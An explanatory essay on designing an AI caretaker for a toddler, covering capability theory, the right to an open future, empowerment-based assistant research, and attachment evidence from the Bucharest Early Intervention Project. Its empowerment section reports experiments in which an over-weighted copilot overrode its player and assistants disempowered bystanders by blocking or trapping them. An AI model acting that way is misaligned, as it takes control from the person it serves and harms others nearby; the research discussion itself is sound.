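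The trials available at the time were small, and their lessons were mostly about design. Prazak and colleagues reported in 2004 that children became passive when a robot did too much for them. One girl played with the robot for more than an hour and said she enjoyed not needing another person. Poletz and colleagues found in 2010 that teachers had underestimated what children with impairments could do until they saw the children carry out tasks with a robot. So if a ball rolls out of a child's reach, a robot would do better to wait and see what she tries, because fetching it immediately may spoil the best part of the game.

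These results don't show that a robot makes a child more able to play over months or years, and there is still little later evidence. The University of Cambridge's report on AI toys came out only in March 2026. The closest long-term evidence is about screens. Coyne and colleagues linked keeping toddlers busy with media to later behaviour problems.

Robots can free up a carer in two ways. A machine can entertain Mira while her grandmother does the washing, as tablets already do in many families, or it can do the washing while her grandmother plays with her. The early argument for robots applies to both uses, but the second is safer because it gives Mira more opportunities without making a machine her playmate.

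### What children put on the list themselves

Biggeri and colleagues wanted to know which capabilities children would choose. In May 2004 they interviewed 104 of the 105 elected or selected delegates to the Children's World Congress on Child Labour in Florence. The delegates were aged 11 to 17, and about two-thirds were at least 15. Just over half came from developing countries, and 57% had worked.

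The interviewers first asked each child what the most important opportunities in a child's life are, without showing a list. They sorted the answers into fourteen categories that Biggeri had prepared. Then they went through all fourteen and asked how much each had mattered in the child's own life and how much it matters for children in general. Finally, each child picked the three most important.

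| | Named without prompting | In the child's top three |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Love and care | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Leisure | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| Life and physical health | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Freedom from exploitation | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Mobility | 3.8% | 0% |

The researchers decided in advance to count a capability as relevant if at least one child named it unprompted and a majority called it important or very important for children. All fourteen passed, and even the lowest-rated, religion and identity, got 82%. The test was easy to pass, because few people will tell an interviewer that respect or shelter is unimportant for children. Around twenty children also gave answers that did not fit the fourteen categories at first, and the researchers later absorbed these answers into the existing categories.

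The high score for education is not surprising at a congress against child labour, where many delegates had left work for school or training. The result for leisure is more interesting because 38% of delegates from developing countries put it in their top three, compared with 8% of those from developed countries (about 21 children against 4). Biggeri and colleagues describe the differences between groups as small, but the difference for leisure is not small. It is also the reverse of what one might expect if people simply learned to want less of what they lacked. Perhaps the children from developing countries had not given up on free time, although the study didn't measure how much of it they had.

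Eight South Asian delegates, aged 13 to 16, also discussed how the capabilities change with age. They rated love and care as very relevant for children under five, but thought children that young should have no say over religion, their use of time or where they go. They allowed them a little say in most other matters and considerably more in leisure. Sensible carers already do something close to this when they set Mira's bedtime but let her decide what the bear has for tea.

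*Children's Valued Capabilities* (Biggeri 2007) extended this research to India and to Uganda, where the participants included street children. Both projects give children more influence over the list than most philosophers have given them, but neither can give Mira any. In Florence, the people speaking for two-year-olds were at least nine years older than them.

### When should a child come first?

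A household AI may have to divide its time between Mira and her grandmother. Nussbaum holds that every person is equally entitled to reach each threshold, so it is not obvious why a child should have priority. Dixon and Nussbaum ask this question about governments, because many constitutions and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child give children stronger claims to health care and shelter than adults have.

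Dixon and Nussbaum reject several familiar reasons for giving children priority. One is that children must grow up to support themselves. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school early, partly because the community was prosperous and the children were unlikely to need public money. Dixon and Nussbaum reply that the court should have considered how leaving school affected each child's range of opportunities. They also reject the idea that children deserve help because they are innocent, since it implies that a sick adult who took risks deserves less. And they don't think a child should get priority merely because she has more years left to benefit.

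They do accept an argument from dependence. Children differ from other vulnerable people because the law places them under the control of particular adults. A state that sanctions this dependence should in effect insure children against the chance that those adults can't or won't look after them. Physical vulnerability alone does not justify priority, since some adults with severe disabilities are also physically vulnerable.

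The argument applies at least as strongly to an AI caretaker, because Mira, unlike her grandmother, can't call the helpline when it fails. A company that sells one and a family that leaves a toddler in its care create a new dependence, so they owe the child someone who will step in when the caretaker fails.

Cost can matter too. Dixon and Nussbaum argue that refusing a child something as cheap and valuable as a nineteen-cent measles vaccine insults her dignity. They also borrow Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's idea of a "corrosive" disadvantage, which causes further disadvantages. Severe hunger in childhood, for instance, is associated with chronic illness and with later mental illness. A "fertile" capability makes other capabilities easier to secure.

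Suppose the AI can take either Mira to a hearing test or her grandmother to a routine eye check this afternoon. Poor hearing could make it harder for Mira to learn words, then to follow stories, then to make friends, so the hearing test should probably come first. If her grandmother were about to lose her sight, Mira's age would not be enough to decide who goes first.

### A formal model, built for adults

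*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the capability approach into a mathematical model of when an AI system helps or wrongs someone. The model covers only people who are competent adults at the time of the interaction, so Mira's grandmother, who loves novels and whose sight is getting worse, is a better first example than Mira.

Her resources, *x*, include her glasses, her savings and any AI device she could buy. Her characteristics, *c*, include her eyesight and her ability to read. The social conditions, *s*, include the library, the buses and the customs of the town. A pattern of use, *f*, is a way of putting the resources to work, such as taking the bus to the library or having a machine read to her. Together these determine a bundle of functionings, *b*, which describes what she would then be doing and how she would be living:

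b = f(x; s, c)

The set of all the bundles she could reach, by choosing different resources and patterns of use, is her freedom, *Q*. London and Heidari then bring in Nussbaum's thresholds. A function *r* rates each bundle on every basic capability, and *m* lists the minimum for each. Her *real* freedom is the part of *Q* that clears all the minimums:

Q\* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ m}

The last element is her life plan. A function *v* scores each bundle separately on every goal that she values on reflection. Suppose her goals are reading and independence. One bundle scores 8 for reading and 3 for independence, another 5 and 6, and a third 5 and 3. The third is worse than the first, which scores higher on reading and the same on independence. Each of the first two is better than the other on one goal, so both belong to *M*, the set of best lives open to her. London and Heidari don't add the scores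 into one number, because they doubt that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale.

An AI's interaction with her is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. *Q\** must not become empty. She must still be able to live above every minimum.
2. For every life in *M*, she must still have an option at least as good by her own values.

Suppose a woman would rather have privacy than safety, and her daughter installs a monitor that reports the mother's movements. The mother may remain above every minimum, but if no life now open to her gives her as much privacy as before, the monitor violates the second condition.

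These are minimum conditions. London and Heidari count help as meaningful only if it also increases her access to basic capabilities or advances her life plan. A speaker that saves her from getting up to put on music adds an option to *Q*, but it doesn't necessarily improve anything important.

### Fitting the model to a child

The first condition survives for Mira, since it makes no mention of her values. An AI must not leave her hungry, injured or without company, whatever she turns out to care about. But the condition is too weak as it stands. *Q\** stays non-empty as long as a good option exists, so an AI could feed her sweets at every meal while a decent lunch sat on the counter. London and Heidari deliberately assess the options people have before they choose, and not what they end up doing. For a toddler, the bundle she actually lives has to clear the minimums:

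r(b) ≥ m, for the *b* that happens

This is Nussbaum's required functioning in symbols. It should be looser for play, because a game that Mira has to join is hardly play.

The ban on exploitation also applies to young children. London and Heidari define exploitation as steering someone for another party's material gain, without regard to her own life plan. An AI that kept Mira watching because its maker sold advertising would be exploiting her, and we could tell this without knowing her life plan.

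The second condition protects an adult's life plan, but it fails for Mira because it permits almost anything to be done to someone who has no plan. Mira has passing preferences, which London and Heidari keep separate from *v*, but no considered goals. If we represent this by giving every possible life the same score, *M* contains everything in *Q*. The condition then requires only that some option remain that scores as well as the old ones, and every option does.

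Someone could choose the missing *v*. If it comes from her parents, the condition protects their plan for her. If it comes from the adult she will become, the AI can influence the values used to judge it.

For a related reason, the model's test for overruling an adult does not work for Mira. In London and Heidari's example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose, the man is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and the pull does little harm. No one can say what Mira would choose on reflection about bedtime. Only the last requirement applies to her without difficulty, so whatever the AI makes her do should do her less harm than it prevents.

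For adults above the minimums, London and Heidari judge further help mainly by how well it serves the person's life plan. Mira doesn't have one yet, so an AI can use their model to avoid failing her but not to work out how to give her a good childhood. For that, the model needs an account of what is good for a child, or perhaps a measure of how many possible lives remain open to her.

The biggest change concerns *c*. London and Heidari hold a person's characteristics fixed, while acknowledging that practice changes them over longer periods, as when an adult learns a second language. In a toddler's case, changing them is most of what care does. The model needs at least one more equation, in which what Mira does today helps to determine what she is like tomorrow:

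c(next year) = g(c now, b now)

Suppose the child has a language score of 1 at two and will need a 5 to follow lessons at six. A year of bedtime stories with an adult adds 1 point, and a year of bedtime videos adds a quarter of a point. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true *g* for any child. On any single evening, both routines can leave her above every minimum, so the original model may rank them equally. But after four years, she has a 5 with the stories and a 2 with the videos.

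Letting *c* change also creates a problem for the thresholds. London and Heidari let the threshold *m* depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual minimum for, say, control over her environment. This is reasonable for an adult at one moment, but it creates a loophole when the person is a child. An AI that rarely talked to Mira would leave her with less language, which could then lower the minimum the AI had to meet. Designers should set her thresholds by what she could have reached with good care, not by what she can do after the care she got.

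## Should the AI keep as many futures open as it can?

Mira is too young to decide what to believe, whom to marry or what work to do, but her carers can already take these decisions away from her. If nobody teaches her to read, she is very unlikely to become a doctor, whatever she wants at twenty. An AI caretaker that can't predict what Mira will value might therefore aim to leave her as many choices as possible. This aim is attractive because it seems to require no view about which choices are good.

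### Rights held in trust

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the idea its usual name in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), Feinberg sorted moral rights by who holds them. Some, such as the right not to be assaulted, belong to both adults and children. Others, such as the right to practise whatever religion one chooses, belong only to adults, because using them takes an ability to make one's own decisions. Children have special rights to food, shelter and other things they can't get for themselves, as well as what Feinberg called rights-in-trust, which are adult freedoms that others must save for them until they can use them.

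Somebody can violate a right-in-trust years before the child could exercise it. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate his right to walk there later. Dena Davis, who also defends such rights, makes the same point about sterilising a young child.

Feinberg based these rights partly on respect for the independence of the adult the child will become. He also based them on her lifelong wellbeing, because he thought people fare best when they develop their own strongest talents and follow their own inclinations.

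Feinberg's test case was the 1972 ruling that let Amish parents take their children out of school early. He objected to an education that fits a child for only one way of life, because a girl raised to farm will find it hard to become an engineer. Commentators disagree about whether he opposed the ruling. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* reports that he did, while Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports that he accepted it, and finds this inconsistent. In both accounts, he preferred the separate opinion of Justice Byron White. White sided with the parents only because the children would miss no more than two years of school. He thought this was a small loss for the children and perhaps vital to the sect. So Feinberg seems to have let parents close some options if the loss was small.

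### The most options, or enough good ones?

Feinberg wrote that education should send a child into adult life "with as many open opportunities as possible". Elsewhere he objected only to closing "certain key options". Millum calls the first the strong reading of the child's right to an open future and the second the moderate reading. On a weak reading, which hardly anyone disputes, carers only have to let a child develop into someone who can make choices at all.

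The strong reading would suit an engineer because it gives the AI a number to maximise. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, whose objections appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, doubt that a child has any definite number of options. "Musician" could count as one option for Mira, or violinist, cellist and oboist could count as three. A designer who listed many kinds of musician but only one kind of doctor could make a music lesson look far more valuable than a biology lesson.

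Arneson and Shapiro also point out that some good lives need an early commitment. A gifted child who trains intensively as a musician may lose the chance of other careers. Suppose Mira practises the violin for two hours a day from the age of five. By fifteen she will have put in about 7,300 hours. If the AI instead divides that time equally among violin, gymnastics, chess and Mandarin, she will have spent about 1,825 hours on each. That may be plenty for enjoyment but too little for a career as a soloist, so spreading her time evenly may also close an option.

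According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, Claudia Mills argues that parents can't avoid steering their children, and that encouraging one option means closing others. She prefers to describe options as encouraged, discouraged, fostered or inhibited rather than open or closed. Mira's grandmother has a garden and nobody in the family sails, so Mira is much more likely to take up gardening than sailing, even though no one has forbidden her to sail.

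How open a child's future looks also depends on who is looking. An outsider sees that an Amish child is unlikely to become a scientist, while her parents see that she could farm, work wood or shoe horses. An AI that counted her options would have to adopt someone's view of them.

Some options aren't worth keeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a child is harmed by missing the chance of a solo career on every instrument in the orchestra, and some possible futures are morally base. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* asks whether it might be good to close off certain choices. If Mira's carers bring her up so that she could never enjoy tormenting an animal, they close off an option, but she seems to lose nothing by it.

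The best reply to these objections is to give up the strong reading and keep the moderate one. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a child should have enough autonomy to make reasonable choices about her life. She needs to be able to think for herself, find and understand information, and act on her decisions, and she needs a range of feasible and valuable options. Nobody can say exactly where "enough" begins, but as with capability thresholds, there are clear cases on either side. For example, a young violinist who reads well and has friends outside the orchestra has enough autonomy, while a girl who can do little besides watch videos does not.

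The moderate reading is also compatible with carers steering the child. The test is whether the grown child could change direction, which depends on things like literacy and knowing that other ways of life exist. Part of the Amish dispute is therefore empirical. Bandman asks how many teenagers who leave school after the eighth grade ever go back. If very few do, losing two years of school matters much more than White supposed.

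### Can the right tell an AI which options to protect?

Millum accepts that children should have some reasonable range of skills and options, but he objects that Feinberg's argument can't establish this or settle what belongs in the range. The argument seemed to let us take each freedom that adults have, work out what a person needs to use it, and make sure that nobody takes those things away in childhood. An AI's designers would have welcomed such a method, because people agree much more about adults' freedoms than about how to bring up children.

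The example of the infant's legs doesn't support it. Cutting them off is an assault on the child he is now, and would be wrong even if he were never going to walk. It also destroys a capacity, which is different from removing some of the ways he might use one. An adult's right to own property doesn't mean that anyone owes him a house.

Millum then reconstructs a more formal argument. When Mira is an autonomous adult, other people may not make certain choices for her without a very strong justification, so they may not make those choices for her now. Millum replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides at the time. If Amitabh lets Bailu borrow his pen today, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow.

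The comparison isn't perfect, because Amitabh can give an answer today and Mira can't. If a carer makes an irreversible choice for her, she can never make it herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the effects of childhood are largely irreversible in a way that most adult choices are not. That seems a good reason to leave a choice to Mira when waiting would do her little harm. But many choices can't wait, such as which language she hears first, and the argument doesn't establish how valuable it is to wait.

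Taken literally, the strong reading also demands far too much. Adults are free to publish newspapers and broadcast their opinions. If Mira had to reach eighteen with the means to do everything adults are free to do, her upbringing would bankrupt her parents or the state. Suppose instead that the right only forbids carers to close options. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptised as infants. The church leader offers to baptise his baby at home for free, and Graeme declines. A mother, Shamina, takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents close options for their children, but it is hard to believe that either violates a child's rights.

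A defender of Feinberg might say that being able to choose is pointless if none of the available options is worth choosing. Millum agrees, and thinks this leads to a sensible moderate view. But on that view, we have to work out which options are valuable before we can work out what the right protects. Millum's later article, *No right to an open future* (2025), argues that there is no distinct right here, and that whatever is sound in the idea rests on the child's interests or her other rights.

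If Millum is right, a designer can't use the open future to avoid deciding what is good for a child. For example, *The ethics of Wegovy*, which discusses a weight-loss drug for children, accepts that abhorrent or trivially different options add nothing to a child's autonomy, then argues that the drug keeps futures open by making heart disease less likely. The argument is plausible because nearly every life worth living goes better with a healthy heart. The main thing the open future adds to a list of goods is a preference for choices that Mira can undo. If two schools would teach her equally well, the AI has a reason to favour the one she could leave more easily.

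It also gives little guidance about the present, which Mills thinks Feinberg undervalued, and it doesn't settle how far an AI may shape what Mira wants. Millum points out that adults' freedoms don't forbid others from influencing their preferences, so a children's right derived from those freedoms can't forbid it either. An AI could therefore leave every career open to Mira and still, without brainwashing her, bring her up to want only one.

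### Measuring options in bits

Artificial intelligence researchers have a measure that resembles the strong reading. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name empowerment, and it measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the form that Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use, a person's empowerment in a situation *s* is

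E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions she might take, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces the uncertainty about the result:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The maximum is over every possible p(a), meaning every way she could spread her choices among the available actions.

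If each action has only one possible result, knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states she can reach.

Suppose Mira could end up on the sofa, at the toy box, by the window or under the table in the next few minutes. Four outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI opens the stair gate and she can reach four more places, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit.

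The measure counts only results that she controls. If a toy has one button that plays any of eight songs at random, she can't control which song plays, so her choice of song counts for 0 bits. If the toy has eight buttons that each play a different song, her choice counts for 3 bits.

One of the new outcomes beyond the stair gate may be Mira lying at the bottom with a broken arm. Over a few minutes, the formula counts this the same as sitting on the landing. Looking further ahead helps, because an injured child can do less afterwards. Suppose each safe outcome leads to eight new ones in the following hour if the gate is open and four if it is shut, while the fall leads only to hospital. With the gate open, she can reach 7 × 8 + 1 = 57 outcomes, rather than the 64 she could reach if all eight were safe. But with the gate shut she can reach only 4 × 4 = 16, so the AI still opens it. The formula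 counts everything Mira *could* do, including staying away from the edge, but a two-year-old can't be relied on to do that.

A better method is to predict what she will actually do and add up her empowerment day by day. Suppose she has 2 bits of empowerment a day with the gate shut. With the gate open, she has 3 bits a day until she falls and breaks her arm on the fifth day, then 1 bit a day while it is in plaster.

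| Total after | Gate shut | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 | 15 |
| 10 days | 20 | 20 |
| 30 days | 60 | 40 |
| 84 days | 168 | 168 |

An AI that looks a month ahead keeps the gate shut. The last row assumes that the arm heals after six weeks and that Mira then manages the stairs safely, at 3 bits a day. The open gate has the higher total from the 85th day on, because the sum includes a broken arm only as a temporary shortage of options and leaves out the pain. The sensible solution is for someone to hold her hand on the stairs, which gives her the extra outcomes without the fall.

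Even without any danger, the score depends on what counts as a distinct state. A tablet with 1,024 videos, each of which Mira can start by tapping a picture, gives her 10 bits, compared with the one extra bit she got from the stairs. If the designer treats all the videos as a single state called "watching", the tablet adds almost nothing. As with the violins and oboes earlier, the designer has to decide which differences count, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

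### Assistants that learn to empower people

The practical case for empowerment is that an assistant can increase it without knowing what the person wants. Du and colleagues trained assistants with the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

where the first term covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's estimated empowerment, and *c* sets how much it counts. Their illustration is a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let her walk.

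In their first experiment, Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person among blocks on a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person was trying to go. They compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the destination from the person's movements. When the person was surrounded in the middle of the grid, goal inference succeeded every time if it had only two candidate goals, including the true one. If the true goal was missing from the list, it succeeded 55% of the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal itself, and the person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference had two candidates that included the true goal.

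This is encouraging for a child whose goals are hard to infer or don't yet exist. But the twenty adults in the second experiment had a definite goal. They played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags, with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers used as a proxy how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one also rewarded for empowerment. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the craft with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

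When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere else. An AI that valued Mira's options too highly might likewise move her on to something else whenever she began to get serious about the violin.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, start from a comparison with a parent, who should empower a child to make decisions of her own instead of prescribing the best outcome for her. Their method suits more complicated settings, and it measures the influence a person has when she acts as she normally does. The assistant learns to predict future states in two ways, once with knowledge of what the person has just done and once without it. Its reward is based on the gap:

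log [ P(future state | situation, her action) / P(future state | situation) ]

Suppose the chance that someone will be reading to Mira in ten minutes rises from 30% to 60% if she points at a book. The probability doubles, so her pointing is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit for that outcome. If the AI reads to her at seven whatever she does, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The method therefore rewards an AI for responding to Mira, which is often what a good carer does. It gives no immediate reward for a fixed bedtime or for a vaccination she has no power to refuse.

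The assistant adds these rewards up over future steps, so in principle it can accept less influence for Mira now in return for more later. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that every state of the world is equally likely to be a person's goal, so the foot of the stairs would be as likely a goal for Mira as the sandpit.

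They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game that requires teamwork, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 points, compared with 5 for Du and colleagues' method and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 5.7 and 6.0, respectively. At one point, the new assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to that pot, although another pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead, as a grandmother might when Mira decides that the bear wants soup.

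Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A family with a baby can go to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Many attachments reduce what a person is willing or able to do. An AI that aimed only at Mira's empowerment would have no reason to value her love for her grandmother beyond the opportunities it brought her.

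### One person's options can cost another's

Mira also shares her home with other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) puts three characters on a small grid: a user, an assistant that tries to increase the user's empowerment, and a bystander. It counts the bystander as disempowered if she has less influence than she would beside an assistant that acts at random.

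This happened in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one case the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself. In another the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her didn't benefit the user. Goal inference was no safer. When the goal-inference assistant could also freeze the bystander, it disempowered her in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment assistant.

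An AI that clears the living room so that Mira can run about might likewise stack the boxes in front of her grandmother's armchair. Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Adding the two together also gives them equal weight, which is only one possibility. Someone has to decide how much a grandmother's freedom of movement counts against a toddler's, because the measure doesn't determine the weights.

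None of these three papers tests its method on raising a child. The only human participants were the twenty adults in Du and colleagues' study, who each played a hundred rounds of the landing game with a copilot. Yang and colleagues cite work that applies the measure to language models, but that work estimates the power of the AI agent, not of the person it serves.

### Helping someone to have goals

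In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks AI researchers should learn from people who look after children. She observes that every generation has had to bring up intelligent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. A father looking after a helpless baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, whereas most theories of morality start from independent adults who bargain with one another. His task is to turn someone who can't make her own decisions into someone who can. On Gopnik's account, carers do this by passing on what earlier generations have learned and giving children a protected place to experiment and come up with their own goals.

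Empowerment captures some of this. Teaching Mira to talk will eventually let her bring about much more, because she will be able to ask for a particular story or tell someone where it hurts. An AI that looked years ahead would have a reason to teach her, and to accept a stair gate in the meantime. It would also have no reason to choose a career for her, which fits Gopnik's view that children should be able to depart from their carers' plans.

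But the measure doesn't distinguish between what Mira can do and what she can get the AI to do. If she says "up" and a robot carries her upstairs, she can reach the same rooms as a child who has learned to climb the stairs. Myers and colleagues measure a person's influence while the assistant is working with her, so a perfectly obedient AI could score very well. Gopnik's carer wants the child to need her less, and a designer with the same aim would have to measure what Mira can do when the AI is switched off.

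Empowerment also leaves out how a child forms goals. In the simple case, where each action has only one possible result, the score is calculated as if she chose at random among the outcomes she can reach, each with the same probability. The score would therefore be the same for a girl who had reasons for her choices and for one who didn't care what happened next.

Mira will learn some of her reasons for acting from other people. Her grandmother teaches her that seedlings are worth watering and that she shouldn't knock down other children's towers. Some of this teaching narrows what Mira is willing to do, and an AI that counted only outcomes would see no benefit in it beyond the options it opened later.

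## Which goods can an AI caretaker not supply itself?

An AI could teach Mira that seedlings are worth watering, probably more patiently than her grandmother does. But her grandmother also loves her. If love is good for Mira in itself, or if she can't develop well without it, part of her wellbeing depends on who looks after her, and an AI may have to rely on other people for that part.

### Three claims about love

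In his 2006 article *The Right of Children to Be Loved*, the philosopher Matthew Liao argues that children have a human right to be loved. He thinks everyone has a right to the basic conditions for pursuing a good life, and that a child who grows up without love is likely to lack abilities that such a life requires. On his account, loving a child includes valuing her for her own sake, seeking to be close to her and wanting her to respond. Mhairi Cowden objected that children do not need love. A conscientious nurse, for example, can feed, hold and talk to a baby she doesn't love. Liao replied in 2012 with more evidence that children need love.

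In *The State's Duty to Ensure Children Are Loved* (2014), Luara Ferracioli bases this duty on the meaning that love gives a child's life, rather than on what love does for the child's basic needs. Adults can find meaning in their work or in a cause, but a two-year-old has no such projects.

Liao relies mainly on the claim that love causes healthy development, and Ferracioli on the claim that it is good in itself. Neither claim alone shows that a machine cannot supply love. We would also need to claim that only a being with feelings can love.

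If love matters only for its effects, an AI that had the same effects would do just as well, whether or not it felt anything. But if love is good in itself and requires feelings, Mira would miss out on that good with an AI that had none, even if she grew up healthy, happy and convinced that the AI loved her. She would be a little like the girl in Skelton's example who wrongly thinks her classmates love her, although the AI, unlike the classmates, wouldn't be mocking her.

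The third claim is the hardest to settle, partly because it depends on how we define love. If love is defined by what it makes people do, such as protecting a child and putting her good before their own, an AI might love a child. But Liao's definition includes wanting the child to respond, and it would be odd to say that a machine loved Mira if it didn't mind at all when she got hurt. Whether any AI system can have feelings is an open question. Until someone answers it, an AI can treat its own affection as doubtful and her grandmother's as real. If a machine's care turns out to be just as good, Mira will have lost little by staying with her grandmother.

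### How a baby comes to rely on someone

The causal claim is easier to test. Much of the evidence concerns attachment, a young child's bond with the particular people she goes to for comfort. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) reports that babies usually form such bonds by seven to nine months, and fail to do so only under extreme neglect or deprivation.

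John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, thought these people serve as a safe haven when a child is upset and a secure base from which she can explore. When a dog barks in the park, Mira runs to her grandmother and clings to her leg. A minute later she goes off to look at the dog. Psychologists call an attachment secure when the child can count on both kinds of help.

The bond grows out of many small exchanges. A baby coos, her father coos back, she kicks, and he waits to see what she does next. In the early months the adult does most of the adjusting, noticing whether she is alert or drowsy and matching her pace. Nelson and colleagues connect this responsiveness to secure attachment and to the way babies learn to handle stress and direct their attention. In experiments with high-risk families, programmes that improved parents' care also made secure attachment more likely,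 so adults' behaviour is at least part of the cause.

A machine can copy behaviour. In NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), the surgeon and child-development researcher Dana Suskind discusses the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. Suskind thinks AI can open this gate in ways that earlier technology couldn't, because it responds to the child. That could make it much better than television both at teaching children and at taking the place of people.

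A child's attachment to a machine would not show that the machine was bringing her up well. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth dummy rather than a wire one that gave milk, but monkeys raised without mothers still developed serious social problems. Nelson and colleagues note that later contact with younger monkeys seemed to undo many of the effects. An AI might do better than the cloth dummy, which never responded to anything.

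### Bucharest's institutions and foster families

The best evidence on what happens to babies without responsive care comes from Romania. When the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, the city had hardly any foster care, and abandoned babies lived in institutions where each carer looked after many children. The project is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

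*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* brings together nearly twenty years of the project's results. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions that severely affect development. The remaining 136 were between about six and 31 months old. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat, keeping siblings together, to assign half to foster families and half to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

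The team had to create its own foster care network. It found 56 families, and its social workers helped the foster parents understand how life in an institution might have affected a child's behaviour. The team then tested the children at 30, 42 and 54 months and at 8, 12 and 16–18 years.

The table gives the average difference between the groups across all these ages, in standard deviations. In the first three rows, a positive number means the foster care group did better. The other rows count symptoms, so a negative number means it did better.

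| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain activity (alpha waves) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking or accepting comfort) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement (too familiar with strangers) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
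| Aggression and similar problems | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| ADHD symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

On an ordinary IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.39 standard deviations would be about six points, though these children's scores may have had a different spread. Foster care had its largest effect on whether children turned to anyone for comfort. It made no clear difference to aggression or ADHD. The foster care group was also less irritable at 16, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

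These figures probably understate how much a family helps. The analysis compares children by the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of where they later lived. By the age of 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families, and 37 of the 65 fostered children followed up had left their first foster home. By then, the trial was mostly comparing children who got a family early with children who got one later. The benefits were still about as large in adolescence as in early childhood.

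### How soon does a child need a family?

The children who went to foster families moved at an average age of almost 23 months, though some were about seven months old and others nearly three years. In their review, Nelson and colleagues, who run the project, report that placement helped most when it came before a certain age: about 12 months for repetitive movements such as rocking, 15 months for language, and 24 months for secure attachment and for IQ at four and a half.

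These ages are less certain than the main results, because the lottery decided which children got a foster family but not how old they were when they got one. The IQ advantage of early placement had also disappeared by age eight, possibly because the children placed later had caught up. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of several studies, likewise reports more secure attachments among the Bucharest children placed before 24 months. It adds that most studies that found no link with age covered a narrow range of ages.

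Another study followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions. Nearly all the children with lasting problems, such as severe cognitive impairment, had left after the age of six months. The study was not randomized, and the adoptive parents were well off and highly motivated. But both studies suggest that it would be a mistake to leave a baby mostly to an AI for two years and assume that people can make up for it later.

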